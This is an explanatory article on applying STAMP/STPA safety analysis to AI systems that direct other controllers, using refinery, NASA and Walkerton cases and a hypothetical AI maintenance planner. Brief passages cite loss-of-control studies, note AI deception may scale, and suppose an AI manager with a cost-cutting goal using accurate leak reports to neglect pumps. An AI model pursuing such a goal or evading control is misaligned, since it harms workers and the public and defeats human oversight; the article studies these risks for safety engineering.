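# AI systems in supervisory and managerial layers of safety control structures

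## The safety control structure and the AI roles near its top

A safety control structure is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that keeps a hazardous process within safe limits. The concept is part of STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed STAMP in the early 2000s and presented it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). People have held most of the upper positions in these hierarchies, while software has mostly been near the bottom, close to physical equipment such as valves and brakes. AI systems now hold some of the upper positions too. An AI manager is an AI system whose outputs direct other controllers, whether AI agents or people, rather than acting directly on a physical process.

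### A refinery, level by level

In an oil refinery, for example, the bottom layer of the safety control structure is the physical process: towers, reactors, valves and the automatic equipment that adjusts them. Operators watch displays and change flows and temperatures. Above them, a plant manager sets procedures, staffing and maintenance schedules. Above the plant manager, a chief executive sets policy and budgets for many refineries, and a regulator writes the standards that the company must follow.

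These people and bodies, and the automatic equipment, are all controllers because each directs something and learns how it responds. A control action is an order, budget, permission, schedule, rule or physical command that a controller issues to the level below. Feedback is information that travels upward and updates the controller's understanding of what it controls.

The general control structure in Leveson's book, which she drew for regulated American industries such as air transport, has the same shape and also reaches up to the legislature. Legislation, regulations, company safety policy and work instructions run downward, and each level makes them more specific. A government standard may require a hazard analysis but let engineers choose how to do it. Problem reports, audits, operations reports and accident investigations run upward. The structure has two such hierarchies, one for designing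 the system and one for running it, and information needs to pass between them. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs.

The scheme requires someone suitable to hold each safety responsibility, but that need not be a government regulator. A manager who sets objectives and lets the level below decide how to meet them is still a controller, though Leveson says this looser style needs explicit values and good feedback. She cites the losses of a Milstar satellite and two Mars probes, where the accident reports all listed a poor transition from close oversight to looser "insight" among the causes.

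### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson argues that traditional safety engineering confuses safety with reliability by looking for parts that fail and for chains of failures that end in a loss. An engineer can test a valve alone and measure how reliably it opens, but that test can't show whether the plant is safe, because the answer depends on what the other valves are doing at the time. In one chemical reactor she discusses, the water valve must always be open when the catalyst valve is open. This is a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid losses. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something has to enforce the constraints and an accident means that the enforcement was inadequate.

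Components can all work as designed and still violate a constraint on how they interact. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

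*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyzes the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands level by level. The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace catalyst pellets. Part of the restart was to warm the reactors with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, gas formed, and the pressure rose. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. Although every protective device worked as designed, the pressure climbed faster than the relief devices could release it, and the vessels burst.

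The operators had no training in starting up this plant. They thought the alarms were normal and had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. They believed the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Their managers had let them write the start-up instructions, though they lacked the experience, and no safety expert reviewed the result. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the original tests, even though the change had led to similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell sites. Government inspectors came once a year, confirmed that the right documents existed and made a few spot checks. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report. The Board did not ask the managers and designers why they decided as they did, and Leveson says that some of the management causes are surmise.

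### What a controller needs

Control theory sets four conditions for controlling anything, and Leveson applies them to people and organisations as well as machines. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, be able to find out its state, and have (or be) a model of the process. In STAMP, the goal includes the safety constraints the controller must enforce. The last row of the table below comes from Leveson's descriptions of the process models of a refinery manager and an oil company's chief executive. The other rows apply her general control structure to the same two people.

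| Condition | Plant manager | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Meet this refinery's production targets within its safety constraints | Meet the company's targets while every plant stays within its constraints |
| Ability to act | Work procedures, staffing, maintenance schedules, orders to shut down or restart | Safety policy, company standards, budgets |
| Ability to observe | Problem reports, audits, maintenance records, talk with operators | Operations reports, risk assessments, incident reports |
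| Model of the process | The upkeep of safety equipment, the state of training, how far people follow the safety requirements and whether these work | A much less detailed picture of each refinery, and a broader one of safety across all the company's assets |

The model, known in STAMP as the process model, has three parts: how the variables should relate to each other, what their values are now, and how the process can change. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while an air traffic controller's needs many. A controller that otherwise works correctly can still fail if its model is wrong. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a false signal in the landing sensors. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

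Feedback can mislead in subtler ways. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, operators commanded a valve and received a signal that it had moved, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. Leveson sees such cases as part of a long trend. Operators who once stood beside their machines could feel vibration and heat, but after designers moved the controls away, they had only the readings that somebody had thought to provide. She extends the argument to organisations. It applies most strongly to the chief executive, who sees almost nothing of a refinery except what other people choose to report.

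At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, two of the conditions failed at management level. By Leveson's account, staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems upward, which left managers with a poor view of the plant. Company audits did identify serious risks, but no intervention followed, so better feedback would have fixed only the first problem.

### Unsafe control actions, and the method built on STAMP

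STAMP is a model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure that engineers built on the model to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. As Leveson and Thomas set it out, the analysts

1. name the losses they want to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to those losses, and the constraints that would rule the states out;
2. draw the control structure, with its control actions and feedback;
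3. ask of every control action how it could be unsafe;
4. work out why a controller might issue an unsafe one, and why people or equipment might fail to carry out a safe one.

The third step uses a classification of unsafe control actions into four types. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a given context. The examples here are illustrative orders from a plant manager.

- The controller does not provide the action. The level alarms on a tower are dead and the manager does not order a shutdown.
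- The controller provides it. The manager orders a restart while the alarms are dead.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or out of order. The manager approves the restart before the crew has tested the relief valves.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long. The manager brings in extra staff for the restart and sends them home halfway through.

Leveson and Thomas call the list of types provably complete, though the types can be divided further. A maintenance budget that is too small belongs to the second type, because the manager provided a budget, but the wrong amount. Whether an action is unsafe depends mostly on its context. Ordering a restart is a normal part of running a refinery, and managers would not have been given the power to do it if it were always dangerous. A full entry in the analysis therefore names the controller, the type, the action, the context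 and the hazard. The method also assumes the worst case, so an order counts as unsafe even if a safeguard further down would probably catch it.

It is not well established how much more STPA finds than older methods. The 2018 STPA Handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional techniques found, and many others. Eight years later, Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist with HAZOP, the process industry's usual structured team review, and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. One of these weaknesses puts STPA at a disadvantage, since the teams using it were often new to it. An STPA result is best read as a reasoned list of ways things could go wrong, and other evidence is needed to estimate how often they do.

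### Four managerial roles for an AI system

An AI system can influence people without controlling them. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas tie control to purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal, usually with supervision and some authority over the level below. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but the declaration is feedback. Air traffic control is the controller even though pilots may disobey it to save the aircraft, because control does not imply obedience. By the same test, software that warns a plant manager about corrosion supplies feedback, while software that decides which crew inspects which tower, and when, is a controller even if the crew can refuse. Some systems fall between the two. Leveson and Thomas are not strict about these cases, since an analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback will usually find the same problem in the fourth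 step of the analysis.

Four roles recur among AI managers. The names are descriptive labels and not standard terms in STAMP.

An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other AI agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Coding assistants do this when they send one subagent to search a large program and another to run the tests. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for safety, with specialised agents doing the data-heavy work and reporting to a coordinating agent, because an agent that takes in too much material can lose track of its instructions.

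An allocator of human work decides which person does what and when. Ride-hailing apps have long matched drivers with trips, a form of algorithmic management. An AI manager also directs the human staff at a shop called Andon Market.

A rule drafter writes the procedures, policies or regulations that others will follow. US officials, for example, have used AI to draft transport rules. A drafter's mistakes can last longer than an orchestrator's, because a rule stays in force until somebody changes it.

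A compliance checker compares actions or documents with rules and passes, blocks or reports them. For example, a language model might screen another agent's commands before they run. Bellay and colleagues propose "critic agents" for the harder task of catching plans whose steps each look harmless but together amount to something like a cyber-attack. A checker that can block actions issues control actions of its own, whereas one that only reports is part of the feedback to another controller.

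### Where earlier STPA studies put the AI

Researchers have applied STPA to AI systems several times, nearly always with the AI low in the hierarchy. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed three systems, none of which directs another controller. The first, a linear regression model in the Netherlands, estimates premature babies' risk of late-onset sepsis and alerts clinicians, who make the decisions. The second, a reinforcement-learning system under development in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes with no human in the loop, so it directly controls a bodily process. The third is a text-to-image generator that artists use for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's concepts and steps carried over to all three, with adaptations for opaque models and complex outputs.

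In public administration, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses STPA's control structure to map how cities govern their algorithms. Its worked example is a tool that helps decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, with wrongful denial as the loss to prevent. The tool is part of a process that officials and institutions are supposed to control.

Studies of loss of control, meaning the loss of human ability to direct or stop an AI system, also place the AI below a human controller. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, model a human controlling a process that contains an AI, and test their framework on an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent scans chat messages for bomb threats. They think STPA suits the problem partly because it can already handle a chief executive controlling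 an organisation of thousands, which they describe as a weaker intelligence controlling a stronger one. They caution that AI may differ from an organisation in its speed and how far deception can scale.

Their paper sketches other arrangements, including automated controllers that contain an AI and people who use AI to help them control something, but its detailed analysis omits these and the management and regulatory layers above the human controller. It lists systems with multiple AI agents or hybrid human-AI controllers among the important cases it has not yet fully addressed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes a generic AI developer, likewise treats the deployed models as the process under control.

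*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closest to an exception. It applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help engineers with hazard analysis. The controllers it lists include the language model, a layer that validates the model's output, a gate that controls what may leave the tool, and an on-call engineer. The hazards it identifies are mostly clerical, such as an unlogged call to the model, a set of guiding principles that changes between runs, and a report emailed while validation errors are still open. A human safety office could make similar mistakes. The tool's developers did the analysis, which identifies ways the tool could go wrong but does not measure how often it does.

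## How a managerial command becomes unsafe

A manager's command takes effect only through the decisions of another controller, whereas the software on the Mars Polar Lander shut off the engines directly. Leveson compares the lander with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized in 1987. Its captain wrongly thought the ferry doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring. The software was similarly wrong about the state of the lander, but the captain's order could do no harm until a crew carried it out.

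Managers also leave details for others to fill in, since each level of a control structure makes the instructions from above more specific. Unlike a thermostat's signal to a heater, an instruction to clear the maintenance backlog by Friday leaves open which jobs come first, who does them and which checks can wait. The manager may never learn whether the crew interpreted it safely.

A managerial command can also stay in force for months. A rule, a budget or a postponement applies until someone withdraws it, so it is a continuing control action. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an aircraft's automatic brakes. If the brakes work only while the controller keeps sending the command, the command has a duration and can stop too soon or last too long. If the controller sends one signal to start braking and another to stop, neither signal has a meaningful duration, and the analyst asks whether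 each comes too early or too late.

Both descriptions cover the same dangers, but the second works only if the analyst remembers to list the stop signal, which is easy to forget when analyzing a manager. An AI manager might have a function for postponing a job but none for reviewing old postponements. The command to resume the job would then be missing from the analysis, and the analyst would not consider what happens if it comes late.

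### The parts of an unsafe command

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gave unsafe control actions a formal structure with four parts, written (S, T, CA, C):

- S, the source, is the controller that can issue the action.
- T, the type, is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action, which must be one that this controller is able to issue.
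- C, the context, is the state of the system or its surroundings in which the controller does or does not issue the action.

The combination counts as unsafe only if it causes one of the hazards on the analysts' list. In Thomas's example, a train's door controller (S) provides (T) the command to open the doors (CA) while the train is moving (C).

Thomas breaks the context down into variables and their possible values. For the train doors, the variables include whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. The analyst takes the variables from the list of hazards and then goes through the combinations. Three yes-or-no variables give eight combinations, and a fourth would give sixteen. The exercise also shows what information the controller needs. If a hazard depends on the train's position, designers cannot make the door controller's commands safe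 without giving it information about that position.

Because the type has only two values, Thomas puts "too early" and "too late" into the context, and he gives the door controller separate commands to open the doors and to stop opening them. The later handbook lists all four types of unsafe control action under T. Either notation works for managerial commands, as the table below illustrates. The first four rows are invented refinery examples. The last is adapted from Leveson's analysis of the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* to make technical safety decisions independent of the shuttle programme's managers. The people who held this authority were called warrant holders.

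| Control action | Source | Type | Context that makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to raise production | Plant manager | Provided | One of the two cooling pumps is out of service |
| Budget to replace corroded pipes | Chief executive | Not provided | Inspectors have found pipe walls below the minimum thickness |
| Permission to enter a tank | Shift supervisor | Provided | Nobody has tested the air inside |
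| Schedule for operator training | Plant manager | Provided | The training dates fall after the restart |
| Approval of a design | NASA warrant holder | Provided | Nobody has determined whether the design meets the safety requirements |

Leveson and Thomas warn analysts to write the actual state of the system in the context and to leave out what the controller believes. Letting someone enter a tank with untested air is unsafe whatever the supervisor thinks. The supervisor's mistaken belief that the air was tested is only one possible cause of that command.

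A managerial command that was safe when given can become unsafe before people act on it. The air in a tank may be safe when the supervisor signs the permit and dangerous by the time a worker climbs in. The analyst therefore has to consider the conditions at both times. People, unlike valves, also adapt to how a manager behaves. One risk in Leveson's NASA analysis is that reviews take so long that engineers start to ignore the need for approval and find ways around it.

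### An AI maintenance planner

Suppose a chemical plant gives its maintenance planning to an AI system. The planner defers jobs, assigns tasks and grants work permits, each of which allows a particular job on a particular piece of equipment. Some tasks go to scheduling subagents, which find a date, a crew and spare parts, and others go straight to technicians. A human maintenance manager sets the planner's targets. The plant's operators can take equipment out of service without asking the planner. The planner gets its information about the plant from job records, inspection results and the operators' equipment log.

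The plant wants to prevent deaths and injuries, and the analysts have identified two hazards:

- H1: a vessel runs under pressure without a relief valve that is known to work. (A relief valve opens to let out excess pressure.)
- H2: someone opens equipment that still holds a dangerous chemical.

The planner never touches a valve or a pump, but each type of unsafe control action can still lead to one of these hazards.

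| Type | Planner's action | Context | Hazard | Constraint on the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not assign a relief valve test | The vessel's only relief valve is about to pass its test date | H1 | Must assign the test in time for technicians to finish before that date |
| Provided | Grants a permit to open a pump | The pump still contains chemical | H2 | Must not grant the permit until someone has confirmed at the pump that it is drained and closed off |
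| Wrong time or order | Tells a subagent to schedule the opening of a pipe before its draining | The pipe is full | H2 | Must not release the opening job until the draining job is complete |
| Applied too long | Keeps valve A's test deferred | Operators have taken valve B, the vessel's other relief valve, out of service | H1 | Must end the deferral and get valve A tested before valve B leaves service |

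The last column inverts each unsafe action to define what the controller must or must not do, as Leveson and Thomas do. The resulting constraints can also create duties for people who do not report to the controller. For example, the operators do not report to the planner, but they must announce their plans for valve B so that the planner can get valve A tested before valve B leaves service.

Caution alone does not prevent both hazards. A planner that refused every permit would never expose anyone to H2 through a permit, but if technicians need a permit to test a relief valve, the refusals would lead to H1. The NASA analysis includes a similar risk that the safety authority blocks safe decisions and loses the support it depends on.

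### The deferred valve test, traced to its causes

Suppose that in March the planner defers valve A's test until June. This is reasonable, because valve B has a current test and can protect the vessel alone. In April the operators remove valve B for repair. The deferral stays in force, and the vessel runs without a relief valve that is known to work.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) sorts the causes of such an event by where the control loop goes wrong. The controller may act unsafely despite having adequate information, or its information may be inadequate. The controller may also act correctly, but the command changes or disappears on its way down. Or the command may arrive intact and the process may not respond as it should. Thomas combines these four classes with the four types of unsafe control action, which gives sixteen basic scenarios to check. He says that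 in projects going back eight years, the approach has always found cases that analysts had overlooked. This is his own assessment of his method, and the tutorial gives no figures to support it.

A wrong goal is one possible reason valve A went untested. The log shows that valve B is out, and the planner's process model is correct. The planner still defers the test of valve A because its target is to minimise lost production, and testing would mean stopping the vessel. Thomas notes that a controller may have its responsibilities fixed in its design, receive them during operation, or develop them itself. The repair depends on which of these produced the target. Engineers can correct a target built into the software, but if the maintenance manager raised the production target last week, the investigation has to move up a level in the control structure.

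The planner could also have a good goal and a wrong process model. The operators' log might correctly record that valve B is out of service, but the planner interprets the entry as a brief inspection and assumes that the valve will be back the same day. A better production target would not prevent this error, because it lies in how the planner used the information.

If feedback is missing, the planner may have reasoned well from the information it had. For example, the operators might have recorded valve B's removal only in a paper shift book that the planner cannot access. The planner's process model is wrong in this case too, but retraining the planner to interpret log entries would not help, because it never received an entry about the removal. The plant needs a channel that reports such changes to the planner.

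Finally, the planner may give a sound order that others carry out badly. It cancels the deferral before valve B comes out and tells a scheduling subagent to get valve A tested at once. The subagent sorts jobs by due date, finds June in the old record, and books the test for June. Or the subagent books the test correctly, but the production supervisor won't stop the vessel when the technicians arrive. In both cases, valve A remains untested after the planner has cancelled the deferral.

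In each case, an investigator who looked only at the vessel would find valve A untested and valve B missing. The causes can also combine. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes that its earlier commands succeeded, especially when it gets no feedback on the result. If the planner marks valve A as dealt with when it orders the test, the subagent's scheduling error also leaves the planner with a wrong process model. They advise analysts to write out whole scenarios because a list of separate faults can hide how the faults interact.

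### Constraints that nobody wrote

Leveson argues that control at any level of the hierarchy can be inadequate because a safety constraint is missing, which she equates with a responsibility that nobody holds. An investigator can find a bad order and identify who issued it and when, but a missing constraint leaves no such record, and every decision made without it may look acceptable.

Suppose the maintenance planner's designers never did the analysis above. They gave the planner one rule about deferrals, that no test may move by more than three months. The planner defers valve A's test in March and valve B's in April. Each deferral obeys the rule, but by May both valves are past their original test dates. The designers needed a constraint on the two deferrals together, and checking each one separately would never reveal that it was missing.

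A human planner might have avoided the problem without any rule. An experienced planner may always have kept one tested valve on each vessel out of habit, and when software takes over the job, that habit is lost unless someone has written it down. Leveson describes a similar problem with machinery, where older designs often enforced constraints physically. In one of her examples, the circuit for a high-power outlet runs through the door that covers it, so opening the door cuts the power. Designers who replace this arrangement with a sensor and a computer have to specify what the computer must do, and they can get it wrong. Leveson extends the argument to organisations, whose growing complexity also makes constraints harder to identify and enforce.

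An MIT group looked for missing constraints at NASA by tracing each safety requirement to the people responsible for it. The chief engineer, for example, was responsible for establishing and maintaining up-to-date safety standards, but four other roles and offices also had a part in this. The group found that engineers had to raise technical concerns through the warrant holders and had no defined way to raise a concern about a warrant holder. It also found that, under the plans, nobody was responsible for making sure that engineers and managers learned to use the results of hazard analyses. Leveson presented the work as an early trial and said that STPA needed more testing at the management level.

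Shared responsibilities can go unmet in the same way. Before the loss of the Milstar satellite, someone made a typing error in the rocket's steering data. Nobody was testing the software with the real data because each developer thought someone else was doing it.

Carlucci and colleagues derive constraints for an AI developer by inverting hazards. One requires the safeguards on a deployed model to match its capabilities. Another requires the system to detect any mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. Similarly, the chemical plant could require that no vessel run without a relief valve known to work, and that if one does, someone must notice and either restore a valve or stop the vessel. The planner tracks test dates but cannot stop a vessel, and the operators, who can, do not track the dates. Unless someone assigns the second constraint, the planner and the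 operators may each do their jobs correctly while a vessel keeps running without a valve known to work.

This method depends on the list of hazards. In Thomas's train example, doors that stay closed during a routine stop do not count as unsafe, because inconvenience to passengers is not on the list. That omission is deliberate and harmless. But the maintenance planner's list does not include exhausted technicians, so the analysis would not limit how many consecutive night shifts the planner can assign.

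### The objection that someone below must still act

A manager can contribute to an accident even though it can't hurt anyone by itself. If the maintenance planner grants a bad permit, a technician still has to open the pump, and may check it first. Similarly, if an aircraft's automatic brakes come on during take-off, the pilots may notice at once and switch them off, a recovery that Leveson and Thomas accept is possible. An accident that needs two mistakes should happen less often than an accident that needs only one.

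They reply that the pilots may react too late, and that nobody would design brakes to come on during take-off just because pilots can override them. That is a good reason to prevent the unsafe command, but how much protection the person below provides still depends on the command and on what that person knows.

Subordinates provide the least protection when a manager fails to give an order. If the planner never assigns a relief valve test, the vessel becomes more dangerous, but technicians have no instruction to question. They would have to notice that a job is missing from a list that somebody else maintains.

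A check is also weaker when it relies on the same information as the command. The permit may be the technician's only reason to believe that the pump is empty. Thomas gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had a primary and a backup O-ring to seal a joint. Engineers originally believed that the rings were independent, but cold and mechanical pressure affected both and contributed to their failing together. For the same reason, a technician who tests the pump for pressure provides a much better check than one who looks up its status in the planner's own records.

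Managers can influence the decision that is supposed to act as a check. Before the Texas City refinery explosion, operators released hydrocarbons through a stack into the open air, although the procedure required them to use a venting system. Their supervisors favoured the shortcut because it made the start-up much faster and had worked many times. Thomas argues that the operators' choice should not be modelled as a random error, since it was predictable from the circumstances. The accident shows that a step requiring human action may add little protection when the people taking it are under the manager's influence, but one case with human supervisors can't show how often people would take a similar shortcut favoured by an AI manager.

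The objection is therefore strongest when the person below has separate information, enough time to use it and the power to refuse, and much weaker when the next controller down is software. For example, if a scheduling subagent books whatever the planner sends, the first person who can question the order may be the technician who has come to open the pump.

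## How a wrong goal or process model at the top spreads downward

If an AI maintenance planner issues bad permits because of a rule it applies to every pump in a plant, a technician who refuses to open one pump protects only that pump. The other technicians still hold bad permits. The reach of a goal, belief or command is the number and variety of lower-level decisions it shapes. Reach usually grows with height in the control structure. Leveson similarly argues that a bad valve design may contribute to several accidents of one kind, while weaknesses such as poor management of change contribute to many kinds of loss across a company or an industry.

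### From one belief to a thousand correct actions

Suppose an AI manager sets inspection dates for 1,000 pumps at a company's chemical plants. In its process model, a new type of seal lasts five years, a figure taken from the manufacturer's tests. The seals last two years with the solvents this company uses.

The manager orders an inspection every four years. Crews at every plant follow the order on time and do the work well, but the seals begin to leak in the third year. Nobody below the manager has made a mistake. A backup program alerts supervisors to overdue inspections, but it takes its due dates from the manager's schedule, so it raises no alert. The manager's wrong belief also limits the feedback that could correct it, because the company learns the condition of its seals from inspections and the manager has ordered too few.

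A check on the command itself can also contain the error. An outside company that checked the flight software missed the mistyped constant in the Milstar rocket's steering data, which was a tenth of its proper value. Leveson says one of the company's offices compared the constant with a reference table that already contained the wrong value, so the two matched. Another office had the correct value from a design report, but its job was to check the design, not the numbers loaded onto the rocket. The contractor's own quality staff confirmed only that the sign-off report had the right signatures. Leveson concludes that each part of the outside company's process did its job correctly, but that the process as a whole could not have caught the error.

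Backups can also make the people at the top overconfident. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that before the loss of *Challenger*, the second O-ring helped convince the people deciding whether to launch that the shuttle would survive cold weather even if the first ring failed.

### The same average with a much worse bad day

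Errors from a shared source are not necessarily more frequent on average. If N subordinates each make one decision a day, and each decision is wrong with probability p, the expected number of errors a day is Np, whether or not the errors are correlated.

The variance, which measures how widely the daily total swings around that average, does depend on the connection. Each subordinate contributes p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between the errors of any two subordinates, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a further rp(1 − p). The total is

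Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With 1,000 subordinates and an error probability of 1%, the results are as follows. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation r | Expected errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10 | about 99 |

If the 1,000 subordinates make errors independently, between 4 and 16 of them are wrong on most days. If they share all their errors, none are wrong on 99 days in 100, and all 1,000 are wrong on the remaining day. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any two people, triples the standard deviation of the daily number of errors.

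Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on how the harm adds up. If every error costs the same to fix, the long-run cost is the same either way. But if the company's crews can repair only 50 pumps a day, independent errors will almost never overwhelm them, while fully shared errors will do so about once every hundred days. If a single error is enough to cause a disaster, independent errors are worse, because they produce at least one dangerous mistake almost every day, while fully shared errors produce them on only one day in a hundred.

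Correlated errors weaken backups the most. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of faults will both miss about one fault in 10,000. If they share all their errors, they will both miss one in 100. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes a double miss about eleven times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

Shared errors also make a good record less informative. Independent errors would number about 300 over 30 days, so managers would soon notice the problem. If the errors were fully shared, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in that time. Quality engineers on the Milstar launch had rated the preparation of the constants as low risk because earlier launches had shown no problems there.

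The formula simplifies real organisations by using one correlation, r, for every pair, although crews at the same plant probably share more errors than crews at different plants. For AI managers, the important unknown is r, which someone has to measure for each arrangement of agents or workers.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

The manager of the 1,000 pumps had a sound goal, to prevent leaks, but a wrong process model. Good feedback can correct the process model. When reports of leaking seals arrive, a manager with this goal has a reason to shorten the inspection interval if it connects the leaks with the age of the seals.

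Now suppose the manager knows that the seals last two years, but its goal is to spend as little as possible on maintenance before the end of the financial year. Better sensors would only help it pursue this wrong goal. Accurate leak reports would not make it order more inspections, but they may help it find the pumps whose leaks cost least this year, so that it can neglect those.

An investigator can try to tell a wrong goal from a wrong process model by looking at what the controller did after it received accurate feedback. If it changed its command, the process model was probably wrong. If it did not, the goal may have been wrong, but the controller may also have disbelieved or misunderstood the feedback.

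A wrong belief at one level can also become a wrong goal at the next. A chief executive who mistakenly thinks the plants are overstaffed may cut their budgets, and each plant manager then has a lower spending target to meet. Even if the plant managers know the chief executive is wrong, the target stays the same unless they can report the error and someone above them acts on the report.

### Walkerton

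In May 2000, after days of heavy rain, bacteria from farm manure entered a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. Stan Koebel managed the water utility, and his brother Frank was its foreman. They routinely added too little chlorine, and Frank did not measure the chlorine level on the days when doing so would almost certainly have revealed the contamination.

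The Ontario government argued at the Walkerton inquiry that the operators were solely responsible. O'Connor (2002), who led the inquiry, rejected this argument in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*. Leveson also concluded that the operators were not solely responsible after examining the goals, actions, process models and feedback at each level above the utility.

One failure predated the budget cuts that later weakened oversight. The provincial environment ministry approved the well in 1979 without any operating conditions, although officials recognised that surface water could contaminate it. In 1994 the province's guidelines began to call for continuous monitoring of chlorine and cloudiness at wells of this kind, but the ministry never reviewed its old approvals, and its inspectors treated the well as secure.

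Other controls disappeared after the 1995 election. According to *The Ministry of the Environment Budget Reductions*, a chapter of the Walkerton Inquiry's full report, the government's central agencies told the ministry to plan a 40% budget cut for 1996–97 and another 20% for the following year. They did not review whether the ministry could still carry out its legal duties. The ministry only had to work out how to reach the targets, so a decision made above it had become its goal. The ministry warned in its plan that illegal or improper actions might go undetected. Cabinet approved the plan in February 1996, and nobody carried out a risk assessment. The ministry lost more than 750 employees by the inquiry's count, and 900 by Leveson's.

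| Decision above the utility | Control or feedback missing as a result | Effect at Walkerton, according to the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the well's 1979 approval unchanged | Continuous monitors | The monitors would have prevented the outbreak |
| Ending government water testing in 1996 without a binding rule on reporting | Direct reports of unsafe water to health officials | A rule would have spared 300 to 400 people from illness, but probably saved no lives |
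| Cutting the ministry's budget | Inspections, which fell from 16 to 10 a year at the local office | A follow-up visit became less likely, though it might not have happened anyway |

Leveson adds that the province stopped its own drinking-water surveillance programme in 1997. It had also disbanded a committee that reviewed the ministry's standards.

The end of government water testing most clearly shows how far the effects of a decision at the top can spread. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation* describes a guideline that asked laboratories to tell the ministry about unsafe results, and the ministry to tell local health officials. Planners wanted two to three years to hand the testing over to private laboratories, but the government gave towns about two months. Some private laboratories knew of the guideline and chose not to follow it because they believed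 that only a law could override their duty of confidentiality to clients. By following their own professional standards, they cut off feedback to the authorities.

In January 1997 a ministry supervisor in another part of Ontario wrote that the number of unsafe results reaching his office had "dropped dramatically" since government laboratories stopped testing. Anyone who saw only the totals could have concluded that the water was getting cleaner. Reporting was already unreliable before the change. In a 1995 survey, only six of the 21 health units that replied said the ministry was notifying them as the guideline required.

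The government's aim of reducing regulation spread without anyone having to order it. A ministry lawyer doubted that a new reporting rule was even "a starter" with the government, and the ministry did not propose one. In August 1997, the health minister asked for a change in the law, and the environment minister replied that the existing guideline dealt with the matter.

It is hard to say whether the people at the top had a wrong process model or a wrong goal. The premier and the environment minister testified that they had thought the risks were manageable, which suggests a wrong model. But Leveson describes one episode that looks more like a wrong goal. In 1997 senior officials warned that the cuts had left the ministry open to negligence lawsuits. The government, which had dismissed warnings about public health, responded to this one by passing a law that protected it from such lawsuits.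 The feedback was accurate, but the government's response did not make the water any safer. The reporting rule came in August 2000, after the deaths.

When the contamination arrived, the private laboratory told only the utility. Stan Koebel had the results on 17 May. He flushed the system and added chlorine, but he assured health officials that the water was fine, to hide that he had run another well without a chlorinator. He also misled the province's environmental emergency centre when it contacted him. Health officials and the centre could have checked each other, but both relied on Koebel. Health officials did not tell residents to boil their water until 21 May. O'Connor found that they would have done so by 19 May if they had seen the results.

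Walkerton only partly fits the pattern of subordinates faithfully carrying out a bad order. The private laboratories come close to it, but the Koebels had knowingly broken guidelines for years. The rule was also missing throughout the province, while the disaster required a vulnerable well, nearby manure, exceptional rain and poor operators. A mistake like this can leave many places exposed but cause harm in only a few.

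### The case for central direction, and for local discretion

The Koebels' conduct also supports more central direction. For more than 20 years, utility staff had used their freedom to skip measurements and invent the readings, and some residents pressed Stan Koebel to use less chlorine because they disliked the taste. O'Connor thought it unreasonable to expect the operators of every small water system to recognise a vulnerable source. A correct central order to install monitors, probably with an automatic shut-off, would have protected the town whatever the operators believed.

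Laboratories that tested patient samples already worked under a central rule of this kind, a law requiring them to report certain diseases to health officials within 24 hours. Ontario's chief medical officer at the time of the change told the Walkerton Inquiry that, in his experience, legal requirements made reporting more reliable. He based this on professional judgement rather than a measured comparison.

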